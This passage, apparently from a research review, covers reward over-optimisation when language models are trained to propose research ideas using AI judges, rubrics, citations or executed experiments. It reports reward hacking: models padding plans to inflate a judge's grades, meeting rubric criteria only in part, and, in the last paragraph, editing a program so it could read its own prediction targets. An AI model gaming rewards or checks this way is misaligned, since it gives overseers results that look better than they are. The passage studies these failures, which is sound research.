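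Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels had no noise, and 95–96% when about a third of them were flipped. But log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, so there is stronger evidence for slow growth than for this particular formula. They haven't tested the formula on human preferences or by training a model with RL.

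The decline also appears with rubric rewards, where a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers on ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by 21.5 percentage points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. They point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't produce this, because it would raise or lower all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

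None of these studies measured such a curve for research significance. In most of them, the score treated as true came from another model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want. For a model trained on citations, that is the difference between citations and significance. A better model or more training papers would make predictions of citations more accurate, but would not make citations a better guide to significance.

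### The nearest curve for research

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a curve for the quality of research plans. A language model extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters then learned to write plans of up to 750 words without receiving the criteria. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the criteria and seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws.

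The grades the copy gave kept improving throughout training, but those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to lag after about step 120. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the copy's grades, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated these plans as less efficient in cost and effort. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with those of the starting model for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's. They also considered 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan. But they found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. The later conference version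 of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

This is better evidence than the language models' votes for Scientific Thinker, because people did the judging. But the plans served goals that somebody else had chosen, and Goel and colleagues deliberately leave researchers to judge a goal's value. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts in the Stanford studies were too optimistic about a model's ideas before execution. The experts who judged the plans also rated no version of the model from after step 100, so we don't know whether their opinion would have fallen with more training. Blind ratings of ideas from several stages of training would show this, and could also show how significance changes during training if the experts were asked to rate it directly.

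### A narrower range of ideas

Some failures are visible only across many ideas. If a judge scores each idea separately, a model can get a high reward for writing the same good idea repeatedly.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 generated ideas with human papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. They combined five idea-generating systems with five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and four of the systems could search for more. Generated ideas in the same area were more alike than human papers, with an average distance between embeddings of 0.554 compared with 0.599. Even ideas from different models were closer together than human papers, with an average distance of 0.570.

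The ideas were also more similar to their starting papers than later human-written papers citing those papers were. About 90% of the ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. This fits Chen, Zhao and Cohan's finding that models mostly combine existing work.

The difference in range is small, at 7.5%, and was largest for GPT-5.4. Part of it may come from the models' uniform writing style, which embeddings also pick up. Tang and Yang also conclude that the generated ideas would have less impact, but this is much less certain. They estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tried this method on real papers, its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

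Nobody had trained these systems to raise predicted impact, so the study shows how narrow their ideas are before that optimisation. The narrowing may also depend on the task. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that two coding agents used diverse methods to analyse one social-science problem. But their question was already fixed, and Tang and Yang found that new methods were common while new questions were rare.

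### Gaming citations

People were gaming citations long before language models could. Authors can cite their own work unnecessarily, and groups can agree to cite one another. In *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012), Wilhite and Fong surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About one in five said that an editor had pressed them to add references to the editor's own journal without identifying anything their paper lacked.

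Official rules can encourage such behaviour on a larger scale. In 2011, Italy began using citation indicators in decisions about academic careers. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) found that the share of citations to Italian research that came from within Italy then rose unusually fast compared with other large research countries. They think strategic citing is the most likely explanation, although a national trend can't show why individual authors chose their references. Some authors have also tried to sway automated reviewers.

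Gamed citations do the least damage to a predictor if they are spread evenly across topics, because they act as noise and largely average out. If they are concentrated in certain topics or journals, a model can learn to favour whatever those papers have in common. Developers can remove self-citations from the training labels fairly easily, but citation agreements between authors are harder to detect, because researchers working on the same problem also have good reasons to cite one another.

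### When predictions shape later citations

A citation judge could affect the data that trains its successor even if everyone uses it honestly. Suppose two topics matter equally, but one has received 55% of the citations by chance. Half of all researchers follow a judge that favours this topic when they choose projects, and the other half divide evenly between the two. The favoured topic then gets 75% of new papers and, if papers mostly cite work on their own topic, about 75% of new citations. The next judge is trained on those citations, which are skewed even further towards the favoured topic.

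The judge would also appear very accurate, because papers on the favoured topic really would collect more citations. Testing a judge on papers published after its training data prevents leakage but can't reveal this problem, since the judge helped cause the outcome it predicted.

The evidence on publicity and prestige suggests that fashions have always worked partly in this way. A widely used judge could strengthen fashions by giving thousands of researchers the same advice, whereas the mistakes of separate advisers would partly cancel out. Models that help to write papers could affect citations more directly by suggesting references.

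This is a prediction from how citation labels work, and the studies described here don't measure it. The size of the effect would depend on how many people follow the judge's advice. A funder could estimate it by choosing some projects at random from those that pass a basic check, and comparing their results with those of projects the judge chose. Experts would have to assess the results, because citations to both groups would still reflect the fashion.

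### Stronger judges and better criteria

Using a better judge during training reduces over-optimisation considerably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies checked each criterion that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weaker judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't increase over time. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

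Independent judges can still miss the same flaws if they all use the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong models compare answers without the criteria. These models preferred the answers from before training, even to those from the model trained with the stronger judge. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria for research ideas could have the same effect if they rewarded a proposal for arguing that it is important without checking whether the argument was good.

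Better criteria can delay the problem. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) repeatedly revised its criteria using strong and varied answers, and performance then took much longer to decline. Yang and colleagues left out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any particular one. Leaving out about half of them reduced the fall on ResearchQA only from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

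Developers can also stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. When Goel and colleagues removed the penalty in tests on a smaller model, the share of criteria met, according to the stronger grader, rose from 23.3% to 29.7%. An independent judge that shows when to stop may therefore be more useful than the penalty.

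Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh judgements as the ideas change. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this *k* times would add βd log *k* to the final gold score, although it wouldn't reduce the loss from selection on noise. Citations are the easiest signal to collect for training the first reward model, but they can't be used to update it, because ideas that a model has just written don't have any. Experts would have to rate those ideas instead.

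### Rewards from executed experiments

A research idea can be judged by running the experiment instead of asking for a judge's opinion. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which one language model proposes changes to a machine learning program, another writes the code, and a cluster of computers runs it. Some of the team had worked on the Stanford studies of proposals, which found that a model's ideas often look better than they turn out to be, and they built the system to correct this weakness.

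They tried it on two tasks. One was to improve how a small language model learns to solve mathematics problems, and the other was to train a small model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Existing models first searched for good ideas by combining earlier successes and proposing new directions, using the results of each batch to guide the next.

| Task | Starting program | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
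|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search clearly improved on the starting programs. Its lead over the best human result in mathematics, which came from a student on a graduate course, is less convincing. The winning idea scored highest out of hundreds on the same questions that guided the search, so some of its score is probably luck. The search was far behind the best human result on training time.

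Si and colleagues then used the results as rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL. The average accuracy of its ideas on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each batch didn't improve. The higher average was still below the unmodified program's 48.0%, because ideas whose code failed to run counted as zero.

The model had learned to propose simple changes that reliably ran. On the training-time task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch were versions of two proposals, replacing one standard component with another or averaging the model's parameters over time. By the end of training, 119 of the 128 were. The model's reasoning also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail to run, probably because they were more complex, so RL made them less common. A researcher looking for one important improvement would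 rather have 127 failures and a breakthrough than 128 safe ideas, but rewarding each idea separately favours the safe ones.

Si and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, penalising ideas for resembling one another. They also tried rewarding longer reasoning and showing the model its earlier results. They stopped all these runs after seeing no clear benefit early in training. Longer runs might have turned out differently. They didn't try rewarding a batch for its best idea, which would be closer to what researchers want.

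Models can also game execution rewards. While Si and colleagues developed the training-time task, models repeatedly changed the program in ways that let it use the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to lock the evaluation settings and feed in the text one step at a time to prevent this. They also haven't tested whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data, so an idea's success could depend on the particular program and dataset used.
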